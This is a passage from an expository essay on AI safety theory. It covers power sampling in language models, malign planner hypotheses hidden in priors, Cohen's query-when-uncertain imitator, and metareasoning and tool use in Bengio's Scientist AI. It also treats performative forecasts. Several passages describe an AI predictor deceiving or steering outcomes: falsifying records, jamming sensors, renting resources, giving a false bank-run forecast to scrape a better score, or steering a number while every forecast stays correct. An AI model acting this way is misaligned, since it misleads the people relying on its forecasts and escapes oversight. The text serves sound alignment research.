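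Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame much of the problem on searching for a single best translation. They drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from models for six language directions. An empty translation appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of the sentences, depending on the direction, and for those sentences it made up only 1.2 of the 1,000 samples on average. So the empty translation could be the most probable output and still be very rare. The random translations also matched the length and word statistics of human translations better than the beam search output did.

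A single random translation still did worse than beam search, averaging 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of translation quality, against 28.6. Eikema and Aziz also drew 30 translations and chose the one most similar to the rest on average. This method scored 28.8. It did better than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, but worse for German. It works because an empty translation resembles none of the others, however probable it is. A predictor that reports probabilities can use the whole distribution more directly, by averaging over its samples instead of choosing one.

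### Sharpening a language model

Interest in high-probability outputs returned with reasoning models. Karan and Du sampled from a model's distribution sharpened to the fourth power, and results improved on more than mathematics. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, went from 21.3% to 73.2% on the HumanEval programming problems, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics problems had reduced its score to 13.4%. On mathematics, a power of four worked best of the values they tried, though accuracy changed little above two. They point out that simply maximising the likelihood need not give the best reasoning. *Power-SMC*, which follows many partial texts in parallel, reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

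Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) later questioned, in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, whether these programs sample from the sharpened distribution at all. They ran a Metropolis–Hastings chain for 400 steps and found that, at high powers, almost every move it accepted raised the likelihood, which made it a hill-climbing search. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 partial texts, about eight of them carried nearly all the weight after 64 tokens, and the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them.

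If the programs are really selecting likely texts, plain selection should work as well. Talwar and colleagues tested this by running 16 texts in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, copying the four most probable and discarding the rest. On the MATH500 competition problems, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 39.0% to 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. They didn't include Karan and Du's sampler in this comparison, so the only evidence about that sampler is its behaviour during the run.

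Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. With a version of Qwen2.5-7B already tuned to follow instructions, this gave the best results of any method, 78.4% on MATH500 against 73.1% for ordinary sampling. With the untuned version, the outputs collapsed into very short texts, and they could not report a score. The same problem occurs in translation, because a shorter text multiplies fewer probabilities together and so tends to get a higher overall probability. The approximate samplers avoided the collapse because they never got close to the sharpened distribution, so, as with beam search, the weak search had hidden a fault in its target.

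Sharpening can also make results worse even when it raises the probability of a correct text. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) studied systems that draw several solutions and choose an answer by vote. Replacing ordinary samples with samples from the fourth power of the model's distribution lowered the score in seven of the nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

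Suppose three arguments lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.2, and one argument leads to a wrong answer with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is spread over many others. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.6 and should win the vote. But if each argument is first sharpened by raising its probability to the fourth power, the wrong answer gets 63% and the correct one 37%. Bayes' rule requires adding up the probabilities of the arguments for each answer first, and sharpening before adding throws away the support that comes from several moderately good arguments.

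Karan and Du had reported that their method kept its variety, because with many attempts it solved as many problems as the original model. Yang and colleagues reply that this test only checks whether a correct solution can still appear, not how much support the correct answer has. They also show that raising likelihoods to a fixed power affects some problems far more than others. The fourth power multiplies the odds between two texts by 1.35 if their log-likelihoods differ by 0.1, but by about 10^13 if they differ by 10. Their remedy, which ranks the candidates within each problem and limits the extra weight given to those at the top, recovered the losses in their tests.

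### Hypotheses that contain planners

Paul Christiano raised the possibility that a hypothesis might contain someone who causes errors on purpose, unlike the accidental errors described so far. His argument concerns Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2^−n. A short program can specify simple laws of physics and run them until intelligent beings appear. These beings might work out that someone in another universe relies on the universal prior for important decisions. If they controlled the part of their universe that the program outputs as its prediction, they could predict that person's data correctly for years and then give a false answer when it served them.

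Such a program might be shorter than the true explanation. The true hypothesis must specify both the laws of our universe and where in it the predictor's data come from. Participants in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post by Michael Cohen, call the second part the "bridge rules". Beings who simulate only the places worth influencing may need fewer bits to pick out the source of those data.

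A hypothesis that contains a planner has to describe the planner as well as the world, which should make it longer than the true hypothesis. Ten extra bits reduce its relative prior weight by a factor of 1,024. Evidence doesn't change this ratio while both hypotheses predict equally well, so after a million correct predictions the planner hypothesis still has about 0.1% of the weight. If the true hypothesis then gives a 0.30 chance of a fire and the planner hypothesis gives zero, the weighted average is 0.2997. This depends on the planner hypothesis being longer, and if it were ten bits shorter, the average would be 0.0003.

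In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski argues that nobody knows how to guarantee that a harmful hypothesis must be longer than a harmless one. Any description of a world with people in it must already cover goals and planning, so a harmful hypothesis could reuse that part while adding little length. Inserting a short piece of code might also turn any hypothesis into a harmful variant. And a prior that is nearly ideal for prediction may be unsafe for decisions, because a single false answer hardly affects average accuracy but can be disastrous if someone chooses when it occurs.

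Demski's general argument does not depend on an alien civilisation. Demski argues that a rich enough set of hypotheses contains some harmful planners, that a powerful search keeps only the few hypotheses that score very well, and that some of the planners will score that well. Because no theorem rules out harmful planners among the top scorers, Demski presents this as a gap in our knowledge rather than as proof that a search will find one.

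Another reply is to penalise hypotheses for running time. The speed prior subtracts one bit of weight for each doubling of running time, so a simulated history of 10^30 steps loses about 100 bits. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Scientist AI's limited inference would similarly put theories at a great disadvantage if they require computation that doesn't help explain the data. Such penalties count strongly against simulated civilisations. Demski doubts that they exclude planners in general, because good algorithms can plan quickly and a program can spread a harmful computation over many steps. Some people argue that time limits favour planners over hypotheses that simulate physics directly, because a planner can choose what to compute.

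### Asking when hypotheses disagree

Cohen's post summarises a paper on a method meant to limit the damage from harmful hypotheses without first ruling them out. The method uses a Bayesian imitator, which learns to choose actions as a human demonstrator would. The imitator is designed to underestimate the probability of each action and use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for help. For example, if one plausible model of the demonstrator gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator can take the lower figure for each. It then chooses the first action with probability 0.5, chooses the second with probability 0.4, and asks for help with probability 0.1.

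As long as a correct model is among the plausible ones, a harmful model can make the imitator ask a question but can't make an action more likely than the correct model allows. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control have a bounded probability under the imitator, and that the questions become rare over time. The proof assumes that the true model has some prior weight.

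One commenter objects that the number of questions could be enormous. Suppose there are N models, all but one of them harmful, and N decisions to make. On one decision, every harmful model outputs the same disastrous action and only the true model outputs a different one. On each of the others, a single harmful model outputs a wrong action and the rest output the right one. Since one model always differs from all the others, the imitator can't tell which kind of decision it faces and must ask every time. Cohen considers this case far-fetched, because most wrong models would make mistakes early and drop out.

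Another commenter sketches a cheaper rule for yes-or-no predictions. Let ε be an upper limit on the total prior weight of harmful hypotheses and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The system adds up the weight of all surviving hypotheses on each side. It answers if one side leads by more than ε or the other side has no weight left, and otherwise asks. A lead larger than ε would survive the removal of every harmful hypothesis. The number of questions is then roughly

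log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If the harmful hypotheses together have 1,000 times the weight of the true one, about 1,000 questions are enough. But the first commenter gives significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, which would make the method useless. Proposals to lower the ratio include a prior that penalizes the bridge rules less. The same commenter worries that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

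The more practical objection is that these guarantees assume the system keeps track of all the plausible hypotheses. An efficient program will probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, much as ordinary training produces a single network, because cross-checking many would multiply the computation needed for every answer. Defenders reply that a program could keep a handful of good hypotheses, and that these only need to include the true one.

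That condition is hard to meet for a predictor that searches. If ten rounds of proposals never include the cracked gear as an explanation, requiring the proposed hypotheses to agree doesn't help. Demski describes a version of the method that requires agreement among the top 100 hypotheses, and its guarantee holds only if at least one of the 100 is both accurate and harmless. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and accept that nobody can be sure of having found them all. A guarantee for exact Bayesian inference therefore applies to the Scientist AI only to the extent that its proposals include the right explanation.

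### Representing an agent and being one

A predictor has to consider hypotheses about agents because people are part of what it predicts. In the July 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues distinguish between predicting agents honestly and being an agent that uses predictions to influence what happens. The same planning can occur in either case.

Suppose one explanation of the grinding noise is that the operator loosened the belt on purpose to get an afternoon off. To find the likelihood of the noise, the predictor may have to work out how the operator would do this, perhaps by loosening the belt enough to make a noise but not enough to cause damage. This is a search over actions, scored by what the operator wants. But it produces only the probability of the noise given sabotage, which Bayes' rule combines with the prior as usual. The operator's wishes affect the prediction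 of what the operator did, but not how the predictor chooses its answer.

In Christiano's scenario, by contrast, the planner's choice is itself the prediction. The planner selects an answer based on what the user will do with it, so the hypothesis would give a different probability if the user had different plans. Kenton and colleagues define agents by this kind of dependence on consequences. Its effect on the predictor's output depends on the hypothesis's share of the posterior. Averaging would remove almost all of the effect at a share of 0.1%, but at 99.9% the predictor would behave almost exactly like the planner, even though the search that found the hypothesis compared only priors and likelihoods.

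The form of the output also matters. If a planner hypothesis has a 0.1% share, a system that samples one hypothesis for each answer instead of averaging would use it about once in every thousand queries, and the planner would determine that entire answer. Sampled text raises the same problem with human agents. The 2025 Scientist AI paper notes that even a language model trained only to imitate text can serve as an agent, because when its input includes a goal, it outputs a sample of what a person with that goal would write. If the owner asks how likely a saboteur would be to send a misleading message about the machine, a predictor can answer 0.8, but a text generator asked to continue the saboteur's message will probably write the misleading message itself.

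## Choosing the next computation, tool call or experiment

With 60 interacting parts, no program can score every combination of faults, so it needs a rule for choosing which to score next. Changing one part at random works, but a cleverer rule finds good combinations sooner. Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that a clever search therefore contains a small controller. Each evaluation the controller chooses uses processing power that the program can't get back. The controller's target is to make the search succeed quickly, whatever the search is for.

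A search depends more on its controller when each evaluation takes more time or computation. With three faults, scoring takes so little that the program can score them all in any order. If it could score only one, its success would depend on choosing the right one. Demski notes that some algorithms already model which candidates are likely to score well, and that when evaluations take a lot of time or computation, it can be worth planning test points for the information they will give. The same applies to a predictor that answers hard queries. Its inference loop scores hypotheses by how well they explain the evidence, but the controller inside the loop is planning, because it scores actions by what they achieve. How dangerous this planning is depends on which actions are available and what counts as an achievement.

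### What one more evaluation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard theory of such choices, rational metareasoning, around 1990. They treat a computation as an action whose benefit is a better final answer:

value of a computation = E[quality of the best answer afterwards] − quality of the best answer now − cost

Suppose the program has scored the loose belt at 0.07 and the worn bearing at 0.08, but finding the likelihood for the cracked gear takes a long simulation. Based on its computations so far, the program assigns equal probability to the simulation returning 0.9 or 0.1. The probability of a cracked gear would then be 0.375 or 0.0625. Without the simulation, the best report is the midpoint, 0.22, which is off by 0.16 in either case, for a squared error of 0.024. Running the simulation removes this error, so it is worth running if the designer sets the penalty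 for a simulation at 0.01 on the same scale, but not at 0.03.

Suppose the simulation returns 0.9, and the program is slightly unsure whether the belt's likelihood is 0.09 or 0.11. Another simulation would determine which is right, but it would change the gear's probability by only about 0.01 and reduce the squared error by 0.00012. That reduction is smaller than the 0.01 penalty for running the simulation, so the program should stop and answer.

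The value of a computation also depends on how the answer will be used. If the program only has to name the most probable fault, the gear simulation is useful only if it could change which fault the program names. Here it could, because the program would name the bearing without the simulation but might name the gear after seeing the result, which raises its accuracy from 42% to 44%. If the possible results were 0.7 and 0.1, the bearing would stay ahead in both cases, so the simulation would be worthless for naming a fault, even though it would show whether the gear's probability was 0.32 or 0.06.

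A controller that looks only one computation ahead can miss the value of two simulations that are useful only together, so the best controller plans whole sequences of computations. Nicholas Hay and colleagues studied this problem in 2012 and argued against a popular comparison with the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines whose payouts the player has to learn by playing. Demski classes the bandit as a control problem because every pull wins or loses money. A simulated pull has no such stakes, and only the final answer counts, so a controller can examine a hypothesis that will probably score badly if the result would be informative.

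Choosing which hypothesis to score affects little outside the computer except the electricity bill and the owner's wait. Faster processors would improve the controller's results, but it has no way to obtain them, and it can't alter the recorded noise. But the controller can distort the answer. If someone rewarded it for diagnosing faults that are cheap to repair, it could learn to skip the gear simulation. The program would then report a 47% chance of a loose belt and a 53% chance of a worn bearing. Both likelihoods would be correct, so an inspector who checked only the scores would find nothing wrong.

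### Choosing what to write

A language model that reasons before it answers must make the same kind of choice among far more options, since it can write almost anything. Two methods from 2025 train this choice with reinforcement learning on ordinary text, rewarding the model for accurate predictions.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about a passage before predicting its next token. The reward was 1 if the prediction exactly matched the start of the real continuation and ended at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, using a smaller model to filter out tokens that were easy to guess. For each position, the model wrote eight chains of thought, and training reinforced those that led to the right token. The table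 shows how often each version predicted the next token correctly on held-out problems.

| Version | Easy tokens | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Reasoning made the original model far worse at this task, so training mostly repaired that. The gain over direct prediction is three to four percentage points, and accuracy kept rising with more training. The trained model also scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with 71.1% against 68.9%.

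A reward of 0 or 1 encourages a model to name the most probable token, not to report good probabilities. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that avoids this:

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

Here c is the written thought, x is the real next token, and p is the model's probability for that token after the thought. The baseline p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If the copy gives the right token a probability of 0.375 and a thought raises it to 0.6, the reward is 0.47. If the thought lowers it to 0.2 instead, the reward is −0.63. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, so confident mistakes reduce the reward sharply.

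The model generates several thoughts for each context, and training reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Training updates the model only through the thought tokens, with no ordinary next-token training alongside. The copy used for comparison has to lag slightly behind the model. According to Hatamizadeh and colleagues, a copy that kept up exactly would shrink the reward towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies, while a frozen copy would become too different from the model to be a useful comparison.

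With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, this raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text reached only 30.9%. A smaller advantage remained after all versions received the same further training, with 42.5% against 39.9%. A 12-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA improved from 42.8% to 61.3%, but its score on the AMC23 mathematics competition fell from 70.6% to 57.2% and recovered only with further training. After that training, the model scored higher than the original on one of the paper's two science averages and lower on the other.

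The reward is biased against variety in a model's thoughts. Suppose half of a model's thoughts give the right token a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Averaged over the thoughts, the prediction is 0.5. A second model whose thoughts all give 0.5 makes the same averaged prediction, but its average log probability is −0.69, compared with −1.20 for the first model. Training therefore pushes toward the second model, although a Bayesian would keep both lines of thought and average them. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove more generally that their objective is a lower bound on the improvement from averaging over thoughts.

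They describe a chain of thought as an "exploratory action" and train the policy by reinforcement learning, which raises the question of whether the policy has a goal in the world. During training, the next token is already recorded and no thought can change it. A thought can earn more reward only by raising that token's probability relative to the probability the copy gives it. Making the copy predict worse would also raise the reward in principle, but that change would also be inside the computer. Longer thoughts might help, but the policy has no way to acquire more hardware. The reward therefore gives the policy a goal of predicting recorded text accurately and no reason to change anything outside the computer. This conclusion depends on the thoughts having no outside effects. If the same model can later trigger tool calls by writing them into its reasoning, it has options that training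 with this reward did not test.

Demski explains in *The Credit Assignment Problem* why choosing thoughts needs a different kind of training from prediction. The observed token shows a predictor which way its probabilities should move. A system learning to act sees only the result of the action it took, not the results the alternatives would have had. Demski concludes that learning to act has to get its feedback from something that has learned to predict. In RLP, the model's predictions do supply the feedback for its thoughts. But Demski also argues that the predictive part must be protected from the part that acts, and in RLP they are the same network, so an update that improves the thoughts can also change the predictions.

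When the model answers a real query, there is no recorded next token to check against. The Scientist AI's run-time search doesn't need one, because it would reward explanations for reducing uncertainty. RLP would heavily penalize a thought that made the program wrongly certain of a loose belt, but a reward for reducing uncertainty would give that thought the highest possible score, because it removes all 1.09 nats of uncertainty about the three faults.

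### Choosing what to look up

Looking something up can have effects outside the computer. Reading a local copy of the repair records changes nothing, but an online query leaves an entry in someone's log, may cost money, and lets the database's operator see what the program is working on. If the program can also write to the database, and its score depends on agreement with the records, it can raise its score by entering its own diagnosis.

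In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow a tool call only if it reduces the approximation error on the current query and its result reaches the Predictor only as information to condition on. The calls must not train the Predictor to steer the world. Claims in imported documents are first relabelled in the same way as those in the training data. If a learned component chooses the calls, its success should be measured by improvement in J, the training objective, which is zero only when every prediction matches the Bayesian posterior. Falsifying the repair records would not improve J, because J compares the program's answer with the posterior and not with the records.

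The rule works best for tools that compute. A simulation of the gear brings the answer closer to 0.375, the correct probability given the noise. But a maintenance log showing that the gear was new last week changes the correct probability. If the system had already answered 0.375, there was no approximation error for the log to reduce. Bengio and colleagues mean to allow such lookups, since they list database searches among the Scaffold's capabilities. The rule therefore seems to need a separate measure of success for gathering evidence. Computing J exactly would also require the posterior that the system is trying to approximate, so a component that chooses tools would have to use an estimate of J. It could then come to favour calls that improve the estimate but not J itself.

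The definition of success also doesn't rule out acquiring resources. In the earlier example, the program estimated the chance that the machine stops before the evening by averaging over ten sampled explanations. That estimate is typically wrong by about 0.10, but a thousand samples would reduce the error to about 0.01, so renting more processors would count as a success. Penalizing computation limits this. If each sample adds a penalty of 0.0001 to the squared error, the program does best to stop after 33 samples, whereas without a penalty it always gains from taking more. Limiting success to the current query also helps, because processors that arrive tomorrow can't improve an answer due today.

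Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scaffold or a person choose the next computation, tool call or experiment, so that any goals are written in code that people can audit. They leave the design of a tool-using agent to later work. They also warn that their safety argument would not cover the Predictor if it were itself trained on its interactions and their downstream results.

### Choosing an experiment

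An experiment can affect the very thing that the program wants to know about. Bayesian experimental design scores a possible experiment d by its expected information gain:

EIG(d) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

θ is the unknown, y is the result of the experiment, and H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. Active inference uses the same quantity but adds a preference for certain outcomes. For the noisy machine, θ is the fault, and H(θ) is 1.09 nats. Suppose each inspection in the table shows for certain whether the inspected part is faulty, and the wreckage from the last test shows which fault the machine had.

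| Experiment | Expected information gain | Effect on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Check the belt | 0.60 | None |
| Take out the bearing | 0.64 | Stops for an hour |
| Open the gearbox | 0.66 | Stops for a day |
| Run at full speed until something breaks | 1.09 | Destroyed |

A program that chooses tests only by information gain would open the gearbox, even though that destroys the machine. A sensible owner would check the belt first, because that is nearly as informative and costs almost nothing. For the program to choose the belt check too, someone has to add the value of a working machine to its score, and the program then has a preference about the world.

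Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. A trained generator would propose experiments, favoring more informative ones. A guardrail would reject dangerous or unethical proposals, and people would perform or simulate the rest. Since nobody can list all possible experiments, a second network would learn to estimate information gain from imaginary cases. For each case, the system would sample an experiment, a theory and a result that the theory predicts, then calculate log [P(result | theory) / P(result)]. For opening the gearbox, this value is 0.98 when the theory is a cracked gear and 0.47 otherwise, and the weighted average is the 0.66 in the table.

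Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information. Whether tampering raises the system's score depends on how the system calculates it. Suppose someone jams a sensor so that it always reports a cracked gear. If the score is the expected information gain and the program's model includes the jamming, the score is zero, because the reading is the same whatever the fault. But suppose the score is the actual fall in the program's uncertainty, and the part that updates the probabilities doesn't account for the jamming. The program then becomes certain of a cracked gear and scores 1.09 nats, more than it would expect from an inspection with a working sensor. Bengio and colleagues propose to exclude such hacking from the permitted experiments and to treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it plans them.

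It also matters which unknown the experiment is meant to resolve. No experiment can change which part was faulty when the microphone recorded the noise. But if the question is whether the machine will stop before the evening, switching it off now removes all the uncertainty without teaching anyone anything. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem on a larger scale, saying that an AI maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might find it useful to make the world more predictable. Scoring experiments only on facts that are already settled removes this incentive but excludes many of the forecasts people want.

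### Does a good predictor have to act?

Some critics of the Scientist AI say that good science requires actively seeking information, so a system that can't do this will always be behind those that can. One critic adds that no amount of passively collected data can identify the right causal model without either causal assumptions or actions. The repair records in the earlier example support this, because repair A's 73% success rate came from mechanics who could see the fault. More such records would make the 73% estimate more precise but no more useful to an owner who can't see the fault.

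A defender replies that causal assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people mostly describe causes correctly. Timing doesn't help with the repair records, because we already know that the fault comes before the choice of repair and the choice comes before the result. A note from the mechanics explaining how they chose repairs would help, and a predictor trained on human text will often have something like it.

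Bengio and colleagues accept that science needs experiments but dispute that the predictor has to perform them. A predictor can work out that choosing repairs by coin toss would reveal how well A really works, and a mechanic can toss the coin. Waiting for a person adds little delay when an experiment takes a month, but it would take up most of the time when an experiment takes a second, as many on software do. Automating the Scaffold would remove this delay, but the 2026 paper acknowledges that the whole system may then be an agent even if the Predictor is not. Separating the Predictor from the Scaffold makes the goal easier to inspect, but fast automated science still needs a component that acts.

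There is also disagreement about whether an ordinary predictor chooses its computations at all. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a system that examines its beliefs and looks for ways to maximise their accuracy. A commenter objected that a standard predictor doesn't search through "epistemic pseudo-actions" for the most accurate one, but follows a fixed procedure that happens to increase accuracy. Demski agreed and withdrew the more dramatic description. On this view, the controller that decides whether to run the gear simulation makes choices, but a network that answers in one pass does not, and neither does a Metropolis walk with random proposals. A model trained with RLP falls somewhere in between, because it doesn't compare alternatives when it writes its thoughts, but training compared many alternatives to shape what it writes.

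Demski still expects highly capable systems to need a real search over reasoning steps, much as people do when they work on a hard abstract problem. Such a system has to decide which questions matter and how much processing power to use on them, and these practical concerns could bias its beliefs. Demski suggests that this bias is limited in people because they can't entirely choose what to believe. A designer could set a similar limit by letting the controller choose which hypotheses to score but not how to score them, and by scoring some extra hypotheses at random. With three possible faults, ten random checks would include a neglected gear fault 98% of the time. With combinations of 60 parts to check, random checks would almost never find the one that the controller had left out.

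## Predictions that affect their own outcome, and predictors that model themselves

The cause of a grinding noise stays the same whatever probability a program assigns to it, but many useful forecasts can affect their own outcomes. If a newspaper publishes an AI forecast that gives a high probability of a bank run, worried depositors take out their money, and the run becomes more likely. A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea its standard definitions in machine learning in 2020. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) adapts those definitions to systems that report probabilities and uses the bank run as one of its examples.

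### A forecast that depositors read

Suppose that once the newspaper has published a forecast q, the true chance of a run is

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Publishing a forecast of 0.2 makes the chance 0.26, so the forecast is too low. Publishing 0.8 makes the chance 0.74, so that forecast is too high. Only 0.5 is still correct after publication, which makes it a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty. Readers can rely on such a forecast because it matches the probability the system assigns to the event once they have seen the forecast.

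A loop can find the fixed point by repeatedly replacing q with the chance that forecasting q would produce. Starting from 0, q goes to 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so after 18 steps the forecast is within 0.01 of 0.5. The loop reaches the same forecast from any other starting point.

Another program might search for the report with the lowest expected squared error. That error is

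f(q) × (1 − q)² + (1 − f(q)) × q² = 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q²

| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast, 0.5, has the highest expected squared error. This error is the sum of two parts, the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, and the unpredictability of the event itself. At 0.5 the gap is zero, but the event is as unpredictable as a coin toss, which contributes 0.25. At 0 the gap contributes 0.01 and the event 0.09, for a total of 0.10. The search therefore picks 0 or 1, where the forecast is slightly off but what happens to the bank is easier to predict.

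Both programs go through the same candidate forecasts and use the same model of the depositors. The loop checks whether each forecast matches the outcome it would produce, and stops when one does. The search compares forecasts by the outcomes they would produce, which makes it planning, even though its only action is to publish a number and its only goal is accuracy. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the loop finds a performatively stable prediction and the search finds a performatively optimal one.

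### When several forecasts would come true

The bank in Oesterheld and colleagues' own example has a more complicated response:

f(q) = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1) × (q − 0.6) × (q − 0.9)

This function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A loop that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. The starting point can therefore affect whether the bank fails, even though the program isn't written to favor either outcome. If a programmer starts the loop at the average of past forecasts, and that average is 0.65, the newspaper will publish 0.9 and the bank will probably fail. With an average of 0.55, the newspaper would publish 0.1 and the bank would probably survive.

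A search for the best score would select a forecast of 1, which has an expected squared error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. That forecast says a run is certain, but the chance of a run would then be 0.946.

A predictor can also steer outcomes with honest forecasts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The published chance of an upward step becomes the true chance if it lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so every forecast in that range is a fixed point. A system that forecast 0.75 whenever the number was below 20 and 0.25 whenever it was above 20 would push the number towards 20 and keep it nearby. Its forecasts would all be correct, so comparing them with outcomes could not expose the steering. An evaluator would have to ask why the system picked one correct forecast over another.

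In other cases the loop never settles. Suppose people avoid a restaurant when they expect a queue, so that a forecast q makes the chance of a queue 1 − q. A loop that starts at 0.2 then alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although 0.5 is a fixed point. If the response has a sudden jump, there may be no fixed point. For example, a central bank might rescue the bank whenever the published forecast is at least 0.5, making the chance of a run 0.1 after any such forecast and 0.9 after any lower one, so that no forecast is correct. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a fixed point must exist if the response is continuous, and that there is only one if a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the chance.

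### What a better scoring rule can fix

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both proper. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no such rule guarantees honesty once forecasts have effects. For every strictly proper rule and every fixed point other than complete certainty, there is a response function for which that is the only fixed point, but a different report scores better. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence.

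They also prove that this is the normal case. For a response function drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, with probability 1, no fixed point short of certainty gets the best score. Under squared error, this is because a small change to an honest forecast adds almost nothing to the squared gap between the forecast and the event's resulting probability, but it does change how predictable the event is, unless that probability is exactly 1/2.

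Suppose a weaker influence makes the chance of a run 0.21 + 0.3q. The honest forecast is 0.3, with an expected squared error of 0.210. The best report is 0.15, which makes the true chance 0.255 and the error 0.201. The forecaster gains less than 0.01 in score but misstates the danger by more than ten percentage points. For squared error and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the misstatement of the best report is

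|q − f(q)| ≤ (strength of influence) × |q − 0.5|

In this case the bound is 0.3 × 0.35, or 0.105, which is exactly the misstatement.

For questions with two answers, a designer can make the misstatement as small as desired by choosing a different proper rule. However, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a tight enough guarantee penalizes some mistakes vastly more than others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more answers, even such uneven rules fail, because the smallest error that any proper rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the influence, as long as the influence is small.

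They also simulated 1,000 random linear worlds with five possible outcomes each, and 948 of the simulations finished within the time limit. On average, the best-scoring report was 0.10 away from the true distribution and 0.15 away from the fixed point, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. These worlds are simple, and nobody knows how closely real audiences resemble them. But the errors are large enough that a public forecaster trained to maximise its score could mislead people even if it had no other goal.

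Their remedy is to have the system hold the chance of a run at its current estimate while it chooses the report. An honest report then gets the best score, and repeating this step produces the loop described above. They show that gradient descent of the same kind also leads to fixed points. The forecasts are then honest, and which fixed point the system reaches depends on where it started.

### Accuracy on one question and accuracy over time

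Abram Demski explored the problem in a 2019 short story about a company that builds a general prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic. The characters disagree about what it will do, and Demski didn't mean any of them to be right. An intern argues that several forecasts may be self-fulfilling and that the machine will need some way to choose among them. A mathematician answers that the learning rule only moves outputs closer to what happened, so the forecasts may drift or cycle. An economist compares the machine's internal parts to traders in a prediction market, who profit by foreseeing what others miss and may therefore want to cause surprises.

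The economist's worry is the opposite of the bank example, where the search for a good score made the world more predictable. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model of prediction markets, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small share of the market. This result is partly reassuring, but traders in the model can influence events only through the forecast, while the economist's traders could look for other ways.

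A predictor's incentives depend on which forecasts count towards its score. Two members of the same team, writing as Rubi and Johannes in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), distinguish between predictors that optimise accuracy on each question separately and those that optimise it over their whole record. Suppose the owner of the noisy machine asks every morning whether it will stop that day, and the true chance is always 0.3. An honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21 a day, or about 6.5 over 31 days. Suppose also that the owner will scrap the machine at the end of the first day if the forecast is above 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 then has an expected error of 0.57 on the first day, and no questions follow. A predictor that minimises its total error would give the false forecast, while one that minimises only today's error would report 0.3.

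Rubi and Johannes point out that a predictor that maximises total accuracy would have the opposite incentive and try to get many easy questions. They also distinguish a predictor that maximises its expected score when it answers from one that maximises how accurate its answer turns out to be. If the second kind could later influence the event, it would try to make its earlier forecast come true.

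All of these predictors would behave identically on historical data, because none of their own forecasts affected it, so the data can't determine which of them training produces. Rubi and Johannes give one argument for optimism, which is that honest reporting is simpler. A predictor has to estimate the probabilities anyway, and working out which report would score best takes further computation that brings no benefit in training. They think training will more likely than not produce a predictor concerned only with the current question, but add that nothing in training pushes towards that outcome and no test can confirm it.

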